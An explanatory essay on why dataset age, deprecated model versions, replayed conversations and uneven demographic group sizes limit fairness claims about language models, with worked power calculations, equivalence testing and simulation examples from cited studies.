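# Dataset age and demographic imbalance as limits on fairness claims about modern language models

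## What a fairness claim about a language model rests on

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and researchers want to know whether they work equally well for women and men, or for native and non-native speakers of English. Many studies of this question use conversations that people had with earlier models, and in many of these datasets one group far outnumbers the others. The age of the data and the imbalance between groups each limit what a study can establish about the assistants people use now.

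In a hypothetical case, a university team collects 10,000 conversations between volunteers and a chat assistant in spring 2023, 9,500 with men and 500 with women. In autumn 2026, a company downloads the collection and has graders score replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The scores average 7.4 for the men and 7.3 for the women, and the company announces that its current assistant treats men and women alike. It does not say which assistant wrote the replies that the graders read.

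To get from the conversations to the announcement, the team first records the conversations. This makes them a recorded dataset, meaning conversations, speech or judgments that someone collects from people at one time and others reuse later. The team then sorts the speakers into groups, using what they reported about themselves or a guess from their first names. The company picks a measure, scores replies on it and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The result, a tenth of a point here, is the group difference, which is the gap between two demographic groups in how a model treats or serves them, on a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because graders could rate an assistant equally helpful to men and women even if it suggests lower salaries to the women. So far, the company has described only 10,000 conversations. Most of the problems arise in the last step, when it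 applies the number to other people and perhaps to another model.

"Current assistant" is also a loose term. A model version is one specific model as served on a given date, and a provider may change or retire it while the product keeps its name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" covered several versions, and that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. This task doesn't measure fairness, but a name that doesn't determine a model's accuracy in arithmetic probably doesn't determine how it treats women either. Researchers often give only the name. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, found that seven of 40 hand-picked recent evaluations identified the tested version precisely.

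### Three dates

Any claim like the company's involves three dates: when someone recorded the data (spring 2023), when the provider released the tested model (say, September 2026) and when somebody reads the claim, which could be years later. The people in the data never talked to the tested model, because it came out after they were recorded. The reader may also be using a different model from the one tested, if enough time has passed since its release.

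For language model research in general, the second gap is long. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, identified the newest model in each of 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. In 2026, that model was a median of 531 days old at publication, and in 97% of cases where Gabashvili could identify a successor, it was already out. Slow journals explain only part of this. Among journal articles whose newest model had a successor by publication, and whose submission dates Gabashvili could establish, about four in five were submitted after a successor was released. These publications are not specifically fairness studies, and a successor may well behave just like its predecessor, but readers should expect the tested model to be an old one unless told otherwise.

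Researchers often don't report which version of a model they tested or when. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined stated when the test took place, and they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about the models tested. A claim such as "AI treats men and women alike" gives readers no version or date to check.

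Iacono seems right that a dated result remains evidence about the system that someone tested, but that the range of things one can infer from it shrinks. Iacono calls this range "claim currency", as distinct from the age of the model, and proposes that claims lose it at different speeds. Under this proposal, claims about how a deployed product behaves become outdated quickly, claims about the mechanism behind an error may last longer, and findings about people and institutions often last longest. Nobody has tested this ordering. If it is right, the company's announcement would become outdated quickly, while a finding such as "the assistant's advice shifts with the topic of the conversation" might still hold after several versions.

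### What age does to the data

Many of the models that produced the replies in old datasets no longer run. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to Claude 1 and Claude 2 now fail, and the company acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives March 26, 2026 as the end date for the original GPT-4 version and October 23, 2026 for its June 2023 successor. Even the August 2025 version of GPT-5 has an end date, December 11, 2026, on OpenAI's latest list. If researchers find a puzzling gap in replies from 2023, nobody outside the provider can query the retired model that produced them unless its weights are public. The old replies are also poor substitutes for new ones. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), an automatic evaluator scored the best newer models' replies to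 the same recorded turns higher than the original replies in roughly 42–46% of cases, and lower in only a small fraction.

The people who use assistants have also changed, as has what they ask. In early 2023, roughly 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had typically male names, but by July 2025 users with typically female names made up just over half (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, reported in the Harvard Gazette, 2025). A mostly male dataset from spring 2023 would therefore have represented ChatGPT's users at the time reasonably well, though 95% male would still have been too high, but it represents today's users poorly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 have also been sending a growing share of the messages.

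What people ask ChatGPT has changed over time. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained the full ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users. Health came up a third more often with GPT-4o than with the GPT-3.5 generation, and the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A different paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing and technical help dominated the early non-work conversations, while practical guidance and information seeking grew later. A test built from 2023 conversations will therefore contain too little of the health advice where unequal treatment could do real harm.

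Some tests come with reference answers, which go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 test whose answer key has China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses the point. They examined five well-known factual tests and found that, in each one, at least 24% of the questions whose answers change over time had an outdated key. If outdated keys cluster in subjects that one group asks about more, the marking errors affect that group more and can create or hide a difference in a fairness comparison. Wording also goes out of date. A question about "the new tax rules", or one that uses a name that a group's members have since dropped, no longer means what its writer intended.

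Finally, once a test is public, its questions can end up in later models' training text. A model may then give the approved answer to a known question about, say, a female engineer but get a new one wrong. Items are easily exposed. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 studies in which researchers had put about 4.7 million test items to models within a single year, though that figure does not establish how many of the items were used in training. Items can also become too easy. When a model gets nearly everything right for both groups, the difference between their scores must be close to zero, even if there is a larger gap on harder questions. A test is saturated when all leading models score this high on it.

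### Scoring old replies and replaying old inputs

What the scores show depends on which model wrote the replies that the company's graders read. The graders may have read the replies in the dataset, which volunteers received in 2023. In that case, the scores support the claim that the 2023 assistant was about as helpful to these men as to these women. That can be useful to know, and a strength of the evidence is that each reply comes from a real conversation with a person who went on to react to it. But the scores don't measure the company's current model, which wrote none of the replies.

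The company may instead have used replay, feeding recorded text to a newer model to see how it responds, as researchers often do. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) and *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) both replay conversations from PRISM, a large collection whose participants skew young, white and educated, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Replay provides evidence about the newer model, and it allows a clean comparison between versions because every model receives the same text. It supports a conditional claim that, given these words, this version responds one way to text from men and another way to text from women.

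How much the condition matters depends on which messages the company replays. A volunteer's opening message doesn't depend on any model's reply, so it transfers well to a newer model, apart from its age. Later messages transfer less well because they respond to what the old model said. Suppose a woman asks about a dispute with her landlord, the 2023 model misreads the question and her second message corrects it. A newer model might have understood her the first time, and then she would not have written the correction. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that replayed conversations fix the history before the tested model has responded. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how assistants call on outside software during a conversation, warns that a model that sees correct earlier turns may copy their pattern and score higher than it would on its own.

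If the 2023 model misunderstood women more often than men, the women's transcripts contain more corrections and frustration, so the newer model starts from worse material with women. A gap in its replies might then come from the older model's mistakes. Replaying whole conversations therefore supports claims about how a model continues an old conversation, but claims about how it would treat people who talk to it from the beginning need further argument.

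Replay also doesn't remove confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something else that affects the outcome, such as the topics they raise. If the men in the 2023 collection mostly asked about code and the women mostly about health, a gap in helpfulness could come entirely from the topics, and equal scores could hide unequal treatment within each topic.

This worry has empirical support, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a conversation's topic predicted a model's advice much better than the speaker's demographic group did. But topics differ between groups more in some datasets than in others. In the four-country *How People Use ChatGPT*, men and women differed somewhat in what they asked about, but under the study's main topic classification none of those differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

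### Imbalance in training data and in test data

"Unbalanced data" can refer to either training data or test data. Training data are the text from which a model learns. If one group wrote little of that text, or appears in it mostly as a stereotype, the model may serve that group worse. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models adopt and amplify the social biases of their training data. Test data are the conversations or questions used to test the finished model. A shortage of women in the test data does not change the model, but it makes the average result for women less reliable.

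Training data and test data can each be imbalanced without the other. A company could train a model on imbalanced text and still detect the damage with a balanced test. It could also train on balanced text and learn very little from a test in which 95% of the conversations come from men. A fairness claim rests on what can be known about the model's behaviour. More test conversations with women would add to that knowledge, while more training text from women might change the behaviour itself. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts poor representativeness among the biases that test data can have, whatever the model does.

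A representative sample includes groups in the same proportions as the population, while a balanced sample has equal numbers in each group compared. If women made up 5% of an assistant's users, the collection of 9,500 and 500 would be representative by gender. It would give a good estimate of how helpful the assistant is to its users on average, but a much poorer estimate of the difference between men and women, because the precision of a difference depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With the women's average this uncertain, a measured gap of 0.1 may be compatible both with no gap and with one large enough to matter.

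Researchers sometimes draw reassuring conclusions from even more limited comparisons. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups well, a question close to fairness but not identical to it. Of the papers that concluded that they do, 30% had not compared results across several demographic categories or between the groups within one. Positive conclusions were also more common among papers that never defined a target population (45%) than among those that explicitly studied the United States (22%).

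The company in the invented case did compare men and women, but the obvious remedy for confounding is to compare them within the same topic, which leaves much less data for each comparison. If one conversation in twenty concerns health, only 25 of the 500 conversations with women do, compared with 475 conversations with men. Any claim that the assistant gives men and women equally good health advice then rests on those 25 conversations.

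## How uneven group sizes limit a measured difference

Suppose the company's graders mark each reply simply as helpful or unhelpful, and find 60% of the replies to men helpful and 52% of the replies to women. The group difference is 8 points. With other volunteers from the same population, the same assistant and graders might have produced a difference of 5 points or 11. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies in this way from one sample to the next. For a difference between two proportions it is

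√[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the share of helpful replies across both groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of conversations with men and with women. Because the sizes enter as fractions, the smaller group matters far more. With 950 men and 50 women, the men add about 0.001 to the sum and the women add 0.02.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference between groups that a study of a given size would detect 80% of the time. A difference counts as detected if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in at most one study in twenty if the groups were really equal. With these conventional thresholds, the minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). The figures below assume p = 0.5, where the standard error is largest.

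| Conversations with men | Conversations with women | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 950 | 50 | 7.3 | 20.3 |
| 95 | 95 | 7.3 | 20.3 |
| 10,950 | 50 | 7.1 | 19.8 |
| 9,500 | 500 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 475 | 25 | 10.3 | 28.7 |
| 1,570 | 1,570 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The smallest gap that a sample of 950 men and 50 women can detect is therefore about 20 points, the same as for a balanced sample of 190 people. With only 50 men and 50 women, it would be 28 points. Adding the first few hundred men accounts for most of that improvement, and adding another 10,000 to the 950 would barely change the result. To detect a gap of 5 points, a study needs about 1,570 conversations in each group. Even with an unlimited number of men, it would still need about 780 women.

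The company can detect an overall gap of 6.4 points with 9,500 conversations from one group and 500 from the other. But only 475 and 25 of these are about health, so it would miss a true 20-point gap in the quality of health advice about half the time.

The same reasoning applies to the company's original scores from 1 to 10, with the variance of the scores in place of p(1 − p). If the scores had a standard deviation of 2, the measured gap of 0.1 would have a standard error of 0.09, and its 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data) would run from 0.08 in the women's favour to 0.28 in the men's. The company would have to decide whether a gap of 0.28 matters before announcing anything.

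Small groups also distort the gaps a study finds. With 950 men and 50 women, a measured gap must be at least 14 points to reach significance. If the true gap is 5 points, the study has about a one in ten chance of finding a significant result, and the reported gap will then be at least 2.8 times the true one. A large disparity in a small group may well be real, but a repeat of the study with more people will probably find a smaller one.

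The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval becomes unreliable when groups are small and a model rarely fails, as is common with current models. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples with a known success rate and checked how often standard 95% intervals contained it. For high success rates and samples below 50, the textbook interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less. Better intervals exist, and one only requires adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data before calculating. Many researchers seem to report no uncertainty at all, since fewer than half of the psychology articles Anglin found in an informal search gave any measure of it for their models' performance.

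### Many conversations from few people

All these figures are calculated as if each conversation were independent evidence. But a woman who has six conversations with an assistant brings the same dialect, typing habits and often interests to each. If the assistant misunderstands her once, it will probably do so again. Her six conversations therefore provide less evidence about women in general than one conversation with each of six women would.

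The design effect measures the loss and equals 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per person and r is the correlation between the outcomes of one person's conversations. Nothing is lost when r is 0, but when r is 1, all of a person's conversations have the same outcome, so any beyond the first add no information. With six conversations per person and r = 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so 500 conversations from about 83 women carry as much information as 200 independent ones. If the men's conversations cluster in the same way, the company's minimum detectable difference rises from 6.4 to about 10 points.

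Collecting more conversations from the same people soon stops helping. However many one person contributes, they never count for more than 1/r independent conversations, which is 3.3 at r = 0.3. The same limit applies to automatic grading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines which people language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers from prompts repeated about 20 times each. The design effect was 5.9, so the answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

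Ignoring the clustering can change a conclusion about fairness. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a well-known comparison of five commercial speech recognition systems, which used 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender, meaning that the error rates of Black men, for instance, differed from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, that evidence disappeared, though the separate differences by race and by gender remained. They note that an interaction may still exist, since 105 speakers are too few to rule one out.

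Even a weak correlation matters if each person contributes many texts. At r = 0.1, thirty texts per person give a design effect of 3.9. Anglin also simulated this case and found that with only 20 people, an interval must be corrected for the small number of people as well as for the smaller effective sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar adjustment for related groups of test questions.

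However, *Who Gets Named* notes that clustering makes comparisons between models more precise, because every model received every prompt and so a prompt's peculiarities affect all of them. A fairness test gains precision in the same way if it sends the same message twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Recorded conversations rarely allow this, since each speaker belongs to only one of the groups. For them, the relevant count is the number of people in the smaller group, which is often harder to find in a paper than the number of conversations.

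### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

When one group is small, a study can easily miss a real difference between groups. With 950 men and 50 women, it would miss a true gap of 9 points about three times in four. Many studies still conclude that a model treats the groups alike if the difference isn't significantly different from zero, which makes a model more likely to pass a fairness test when the study includes very few women.

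*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), a study of car insurance, points out that significance tests also fail when there is a lot of data, because they then flag any gap, including those too small to matter. It recommends equivalence testing, which drug regulators have long used to establish that two medicines work alike. The auditor first sets a tolerance band, say 5 points either way, and then calculates a confidence interval for the difference. The system passes if the whole interval lies inside the band and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses an edge, the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass.

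Whoever claims equality must therefore prove it, and that takes a lot of data. With a band of ±5 points and p = 0.5, a perfectly fair assistant needs about 1,700 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of passing. With 50 women it cannot pass, however many men take part, because the usual 90% interval extends at least 11 points on either side of the measured difference.

The company Anterior has published an audit of this kind for a system built partly on language models. The system reads medical records and recommends that a health insurer either approve a treatment or pass the case to a human reviewer. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted each disagreement as an error. They set a tolerance band of ±5 points in advance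 for differences between groups. The error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to +0.7 points, so the comparison by sex passed easily. The comparisons by age and socioeconomic status also passed.

Race was harder to assess because only 920 of the records stated it. The error rates were again close, at 6.7% for non-white and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval for the difference, from −4.8 to +3.7 points, was just inside the band. That result would pass under the audit's stated rule, but Selvaraj and colleagues called it inconclusive for two reasons. The study had only a 51% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap, below the 80% they required. And when they adjusted for the insurer's treatment guideline and one other characteristic, the interval extended outside the band in all three versions of the analysis.

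They were right to hold back, though I would put more weight on the second reason than on the first. Once the data are in, the interval shows which gaps they can exclude, so the chance beforehand of detecting a gap adds little. A pass is weak if it disappears after a sensible adjustment. The uneven groups also widened the interval. By the formula above, the same 920 cases split evenly would have given an interval of about ±3.3 points instead of ±4.3.

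Auditors should consider the width of the band as carefully as the width of the interval. A five-point band is less strict than it sounds, because the system errs in only 6% or 7% of cases, and a group with almost twice another group's error rate could still fall inside. No statistical method can determine how large a gap is acceptable, so auditors have to argue for a figure, and they should do so before they see the results.

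Equivalence limits also show whether a nonsignificant result rules out a difference of a given size. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested language models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Summarizing this as "no bias found in three domains" would be accurate but misleading, because only the hiring data were precise enough to exclude a penalty of the size in question. The lending and triage data neither detected such a penalty nor excluded it.

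Fairness verdicts based only on a threshold can also change with the numerical settings used to run a model, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different settings and checked whether the verdicts changed. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the threshold, 6 flipped, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. Some of the groups were tiny. One comparison by race used 43 hospital visits from 38 patients in one group and 31 visits from 24 patients in the other.

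### Groups too small for any verdict

Below a certain group size, no result could establish unfair treatment. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated this limit for decisions such as loan applications. If a system rejects 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six rejections before the test indicates a disadvantage, or nine if the system rejects half of all applicants. If it rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, every one of them rejected. At that rate, 35 rejections in a row happen by chance about 2.5% of the time, which is the share that a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction. In a smaller group, the test could not distinguish rejection of every member from chance, and Ferrara and colleagues call this region the "no-power" zone.

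Their method chooses a test according to group size. If both groups include at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the few cases available. The researchers compared this method with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points, using two standard datasets, one of criminal defendants and one from a census. The fixed threshold flagged small groups whose gaps could easily have been due to chance, and missed a large group whose smaller gap was statistically well established. For one small group, it gave opposite results in about half of the random splits of the data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents these errors as a general failing of audits that report a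 single number.

The size-adaptive test is a clear improvement for avoiding false alarms. But it starts by assuming that the groups are equal, so a group in the no-power zone gets the same "no significant violation" result as a large group that the system treats equally. An auditor who uses the test should report the limit alongside the result.

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of starting assumption as a moral question. An optimist presumes that a model serves every group well enough until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist presumes the opposite. Suppose the assistant helps 35 of 50 women, or 70%. Under their formulas, the optimist can accept the claim that it helps 81% of women, while the pessimist will accept no more than 59%. With 5,000 women, the two would nearly agree. A drawback of the optimist's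 rule is that a company can protect a good verdict by not collecting more data. This generally didn't happen in the paper's experiments on existing datasets, because more data also improved the models, but a company testing a finished model gets no such improvement.

Another response to small groups is to lower the standard for them. One earlier proposal multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, partly because gaps in small groups are hard to estimate. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this removes protection from the people who most need it. If a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 points, so the model passes if the tolerance is 1 point. The objection seems decisive, because uncertainty about a small group justifies withholding a verdict but not tolerating worse treatment.

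### Representative samples, balanced samples and weights

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's users are women and the company can afford to evaluate 1,000 conversations. With a representative sample of 950 men and 50 women, it can estimate the share of all users whom the assistant helps to within about 3 percentage points, but it can detect only gaps of at least 20 points between men and women. With 500 men and 500 women, it can detect gaps of 9 points, but the unweighted average no longer represents all users because it counts women as half of them.

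The company can correct the average by counting each man's conversation more heavily and each woman's less, until the men make up 95% of the weighted total. This makes the average less precise. A standard formula gives the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 1,000 conversations count as about 550, and the margin of error for the average user grows from about 3 points to 4. That loss is modest compared with the benefit of equal groups, which cut the minimum detectable difference by more than half. A company that wants both figures should probably recruit equal numbers of men and women, compare the groups directly, and use weights only for the overall average.

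Weighting in the other direction is much less useful because it adds no information about the smaller group. If the company has 950 men and 50 women and weights them to count equally, each woman's conversation counts 19 times as much as a man's, including anything in it that is due to chance. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 190. The estimated difference between men and women doesn't change, because the weights are still equal within each group.

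Researchers may also weight an old dataset to match what people ask today. If health made up 5% of the women's conversations in 2023 and now makes up 20%, the 25 health conversations each need almost five times the weight of the others, and the 500 conversations are then about as informative as 340 equally weighted ones. The reliability of the result still depends on those 25 conversations, which date from 2023.

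Huang and Hooker call for a representative sample in their audits, which makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what an insurer's actual customers pay. But when a protected group is small, an audit of such a sample will often end in "insufficient information", and the auditor then needs to collect more data from that group. Balancing group sizes also doesn't remove confounding by topic.

### Intersecting groups and pooling

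A model may serve women well and Black users well but serve Black women badly, so auditors also want to examine combinations of characteristics. Each added characteristic makes the groups smaller, often very quickly. In a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients used by Herlihy and colleagues, 2,689 were women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, but not age. At 1,570 people per group, detecting 5-point gaps would require more than four million people.

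More comparisons also produce more false alarms, and correcting for them makes small differences harder to detect. With 50 comparisons, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%, which raises the minimum detectable difference from 2.8 to about 4.1 standard errors. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, used 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs in its typical final tests. After such a correction, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 4 to 5 points. Researchers can do this calculation before they collect data, as *Qistas* (2026) does in a fairness protocol that includes tests in Iraqi Arabic.

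In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an audit for models that predict medical risk and tested it on synthetic patients, which are computer-generated records with known disparities. Dividing the patients by 15 characteristics and three combinations of characteristics produced 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, patients who were both Black and uninsured, had only 30.

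The paper's own power table is hard to rely on. For groups of 2,000, it gives a 26% chance of detecting a 5-point gap but a minimum detectable gap of 3.2 points. These figures conflict, because a test that usually detects a 3.2-point gap would detect a 5-point gap even more often. With the paper's reference rate of 30%, the formula above gives a minimum detectable gap of about 10 points for two groups of 308 and about 33 points for two groups of 30. The two groups of 308 have a 27% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The minimum detectable gap is larger for some measures. For example, only patients who have a disease can show how often a model misses it, so if 30% of patients have the disease, two median-sized cells can detect a gap of about 19 points.

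Roy and colleagues compare each gap with the smallest gap detectable at the available group sizes, which is more informative than either the raw gap or the significance test. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest detectable gap for age was 33 points, so a real gap below that size could have gone undetected. Among the single and combined characteristics, race combined with insurance had the largest gap, at 70 points, but its smallest group contained on average three patients with the disease. With three patients, a detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the largest gap among many such groups will be big even if the model detects disease equally well in all of them.

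One remedy is pooling, which means using information from related groups. The crudest version merges small groups into a category such as "other" or "non-white", as the Anterior audit did, and can hide a disparity that affects only one of them. A better version keeps the groups separate but moves each estimate towards the average, with larger adjustments for groups with less data. Suppose true rates typically differ between groups by about 5 points. In a group of 25 people, where the standard error is 10 points, a common formula keeps only a fifth of the measured deviation, so a group that scores 20 points below average is reported as 4 points below. In a group of 2,500, the same formula keeps 96% of the deviation.

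Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that accounts for characteristics groups share, so the estimate for older Hispanic women also draws on data from other older women and other Hispanic patients. They drew repeated samples from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. These pooled estimates were considerably more accurate than estimates made from each group's data alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without becoming less reliable.

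Pooling is least accurate for groups that really are unusual. In the speech recognition data, it lowered the high estimated error rate for Black men and raised the low one for white women, which narrowed the gap under study. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts that data on Black men can help in learning about Black women, but only with care and in very specific circumstances, and warns that quantitative work tends to treat groups as uniform. Pooled estimates can be more accurate on average over 32 groups and still hide the poor treatment of one of them. They are useful for deciding where to look next if the separate estimates and the group sizes appear beside them. Supporting a claim that a model treats a particular small group fairly still requires data from more people in that group.

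## Simulated data in which the true group difference is known

The true group difference in a set of real conversations is unknown, so researchers can't check the result of an analysis against it. With simulated data they can, because they choose the size of the difference, which may be zero, before generating the data. If they repeat the simulation many times with no true difference, a test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of the runs. If they build in a real difference, they can measure how often the test detects it.

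### A gap that comes entirely from the questions

*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) applies this approach to models that accept spoken input. A language model wrote 1,000 easy questions, which were short and needed only common sense, and 1,000 hard ones, which were long and needed knowledge of several fields. A text-to-speech program read them aloud, using female voices for 200 easy and 800 hard questions and male voices for 800 easy and 200 hard ones. Liu then assumed that answers score 6 on average for easy questions and 5 for hard ones, with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of the voice's gender.

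The expected average score is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 for the male voices and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 for the female voices. The men should therefore average 0.6 points higher, a ratio of 1.115, although gender has no effect on any score. The simulated scores gave a ratio of 1.124 (95% confidence interval 1.103 to 1.144). A researcher who compared only the averages would have reported a clear bias against women.

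The false gap disappears if the researcher compares men and women within each level of difficulty. Both groups average 6 on the easy questions and 5 on the hard ones, so weighting the two levels equally gives each group an average of 5.5. The estimate is less precise than it would be with balanced data, because each level compares 800 questions from one gender with 200 from the other. The standard error of the difference is 0.056 points, compared with 0.045 if men and women had each asked 500 questions at each level. The 2,000 questions therefore give the same precision as about 1,280 balanced ones, and the minimum detectable difference rises by a quarter.

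Liu's method doesn't use the easy and hard labels, since real questions don't come with them. Liu instead fed the text of each question to Qwen2-Audio, the speech model under study, and took its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Liu condensed each embedding to eight numbers, and a regression then estimated the effect of gender among questions with similar numbers. The ratio fell to 1.003 with one type of embedding and 1.000 with another, each with an interval of about ±0.02.

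The method works here, but the case is easy because Liu deliberately made the two kinds of question very different, and their embeddings form clearly separate clusters. The method would do worse if a question's difficulty depended on something that can't be inferred from its text. The simulation also doesn't include a true group difference, so a method that shrank every gap to zero would have passed too.

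The results also provide no evidence about Qwen2-Audio's fairness. The model answered the questions, but the scores came from the assumed distributions, not a grader. The ratio would still have been 1.124 if Qwen2-Audio had given the female voices much worse answers.

### Why equal groups and more data do not help

The sample was balanced, with 1,000 questions each from the male and female voices, but this did not protect against confounding. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, had already measured how quickly the problem grows. They simulated a speech recognition system's errors on 5,000 ten-word utterances from each of two groups, with no true difference between the groups. A confounding factor, which could represent background noise, raised the expected number of errors by about 11% when present. They varied how often it occurred in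 each group and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Share of utterances with the factor (first group / second group) | Average ratio of error rates | False alarms, plain comparison | False alarms, controlling for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% / 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% / 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% / 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

Even in the last row, the expected error rates are only about 5.5% and 5.1%. A larger sample makes the false alarm more likely, because it narrows the interval around the wrong number. By a rough calculation, 500 utterances per group would produce a false alarm about 15% of the time, and 50,000 would almost always produce one. Controlling for the factor solved the problem, but only because the researchers knew what it was and had a record of where it occurred.

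Liu and colleagues also simulated the mistake of counting utterances instead of people. They kept 5,000 utterances per group but let error rates vary widely between speakers. The plain comparison falsely indicated a group difference in 14.9% of runs with 500 speakers per group, and in 42.6% with 100. A regression that treats the speakers as a random draw from a larger population reduced both rates to about 5%.

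### The same method on real recordings

Liu next applied speaker and content controls to Qwen2-Audio's actual output on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with two test sets, Test-Clean (40 speakers) and Test-Other (33 speakers). The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On Test-Clean, the rate was 3.2% for men and 4.5% for women. On Test-Other, it was higher for men, at 6.9% compared with 5.9% for women.

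The table gives the male-female ratios with 95% intervals. A ratio below 1 means fewer errors for men on LibriSpeech, but lower-rated answers for men on AIR-Bench-Chat, a set of questions about audio recordings. The last column uses the first type of embedding, and the second type gave similar results.

| Recordings | Plain comparison | Controlling for speakers | Also controlling for content |
|---|---|---|---|
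| LibriSpeech Test-Clean (errors) | 0.72 (0.55–0.94) | 0.78 (0.60–1.01) | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) |
| LibriSpeech Test-Other (errors) | 1.16 (1.01–1.33) | 1.13 (0.88–1.45) | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |
| AIR-Bench-Chat (scores) | 0.97 (0.89–1.06) | speakers not identified | 1.00 (0.92–1.10) |

Liu concludes that differences between individual speakers and sentences largely explain the LibriSpeech gaps. This is plausible for Test-Other, where the estimated gap shrank from 16% to 2%, but too strong for Test-Clean, where men still had about 20% fewer errors after both controls. The remaining Test-Clean gap is not statistically significant, but the interval runs from 38% fewer errors for men to 4% more, so twenty men and twenty women are too few to tell a large gap from no gap.

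In 2021, Liu and colleagues ran a much older type of speech recognition system on the same two test sets and found the same reversal, with plain ratios of 0.86 and 1.34. Since two such different systems both show the gap reversing between these sets, the gaps most likely come from the particular readers and texts. Running each new model on these recordings will probably reproduce the pattern, and it won't reveal much about men and women in general.

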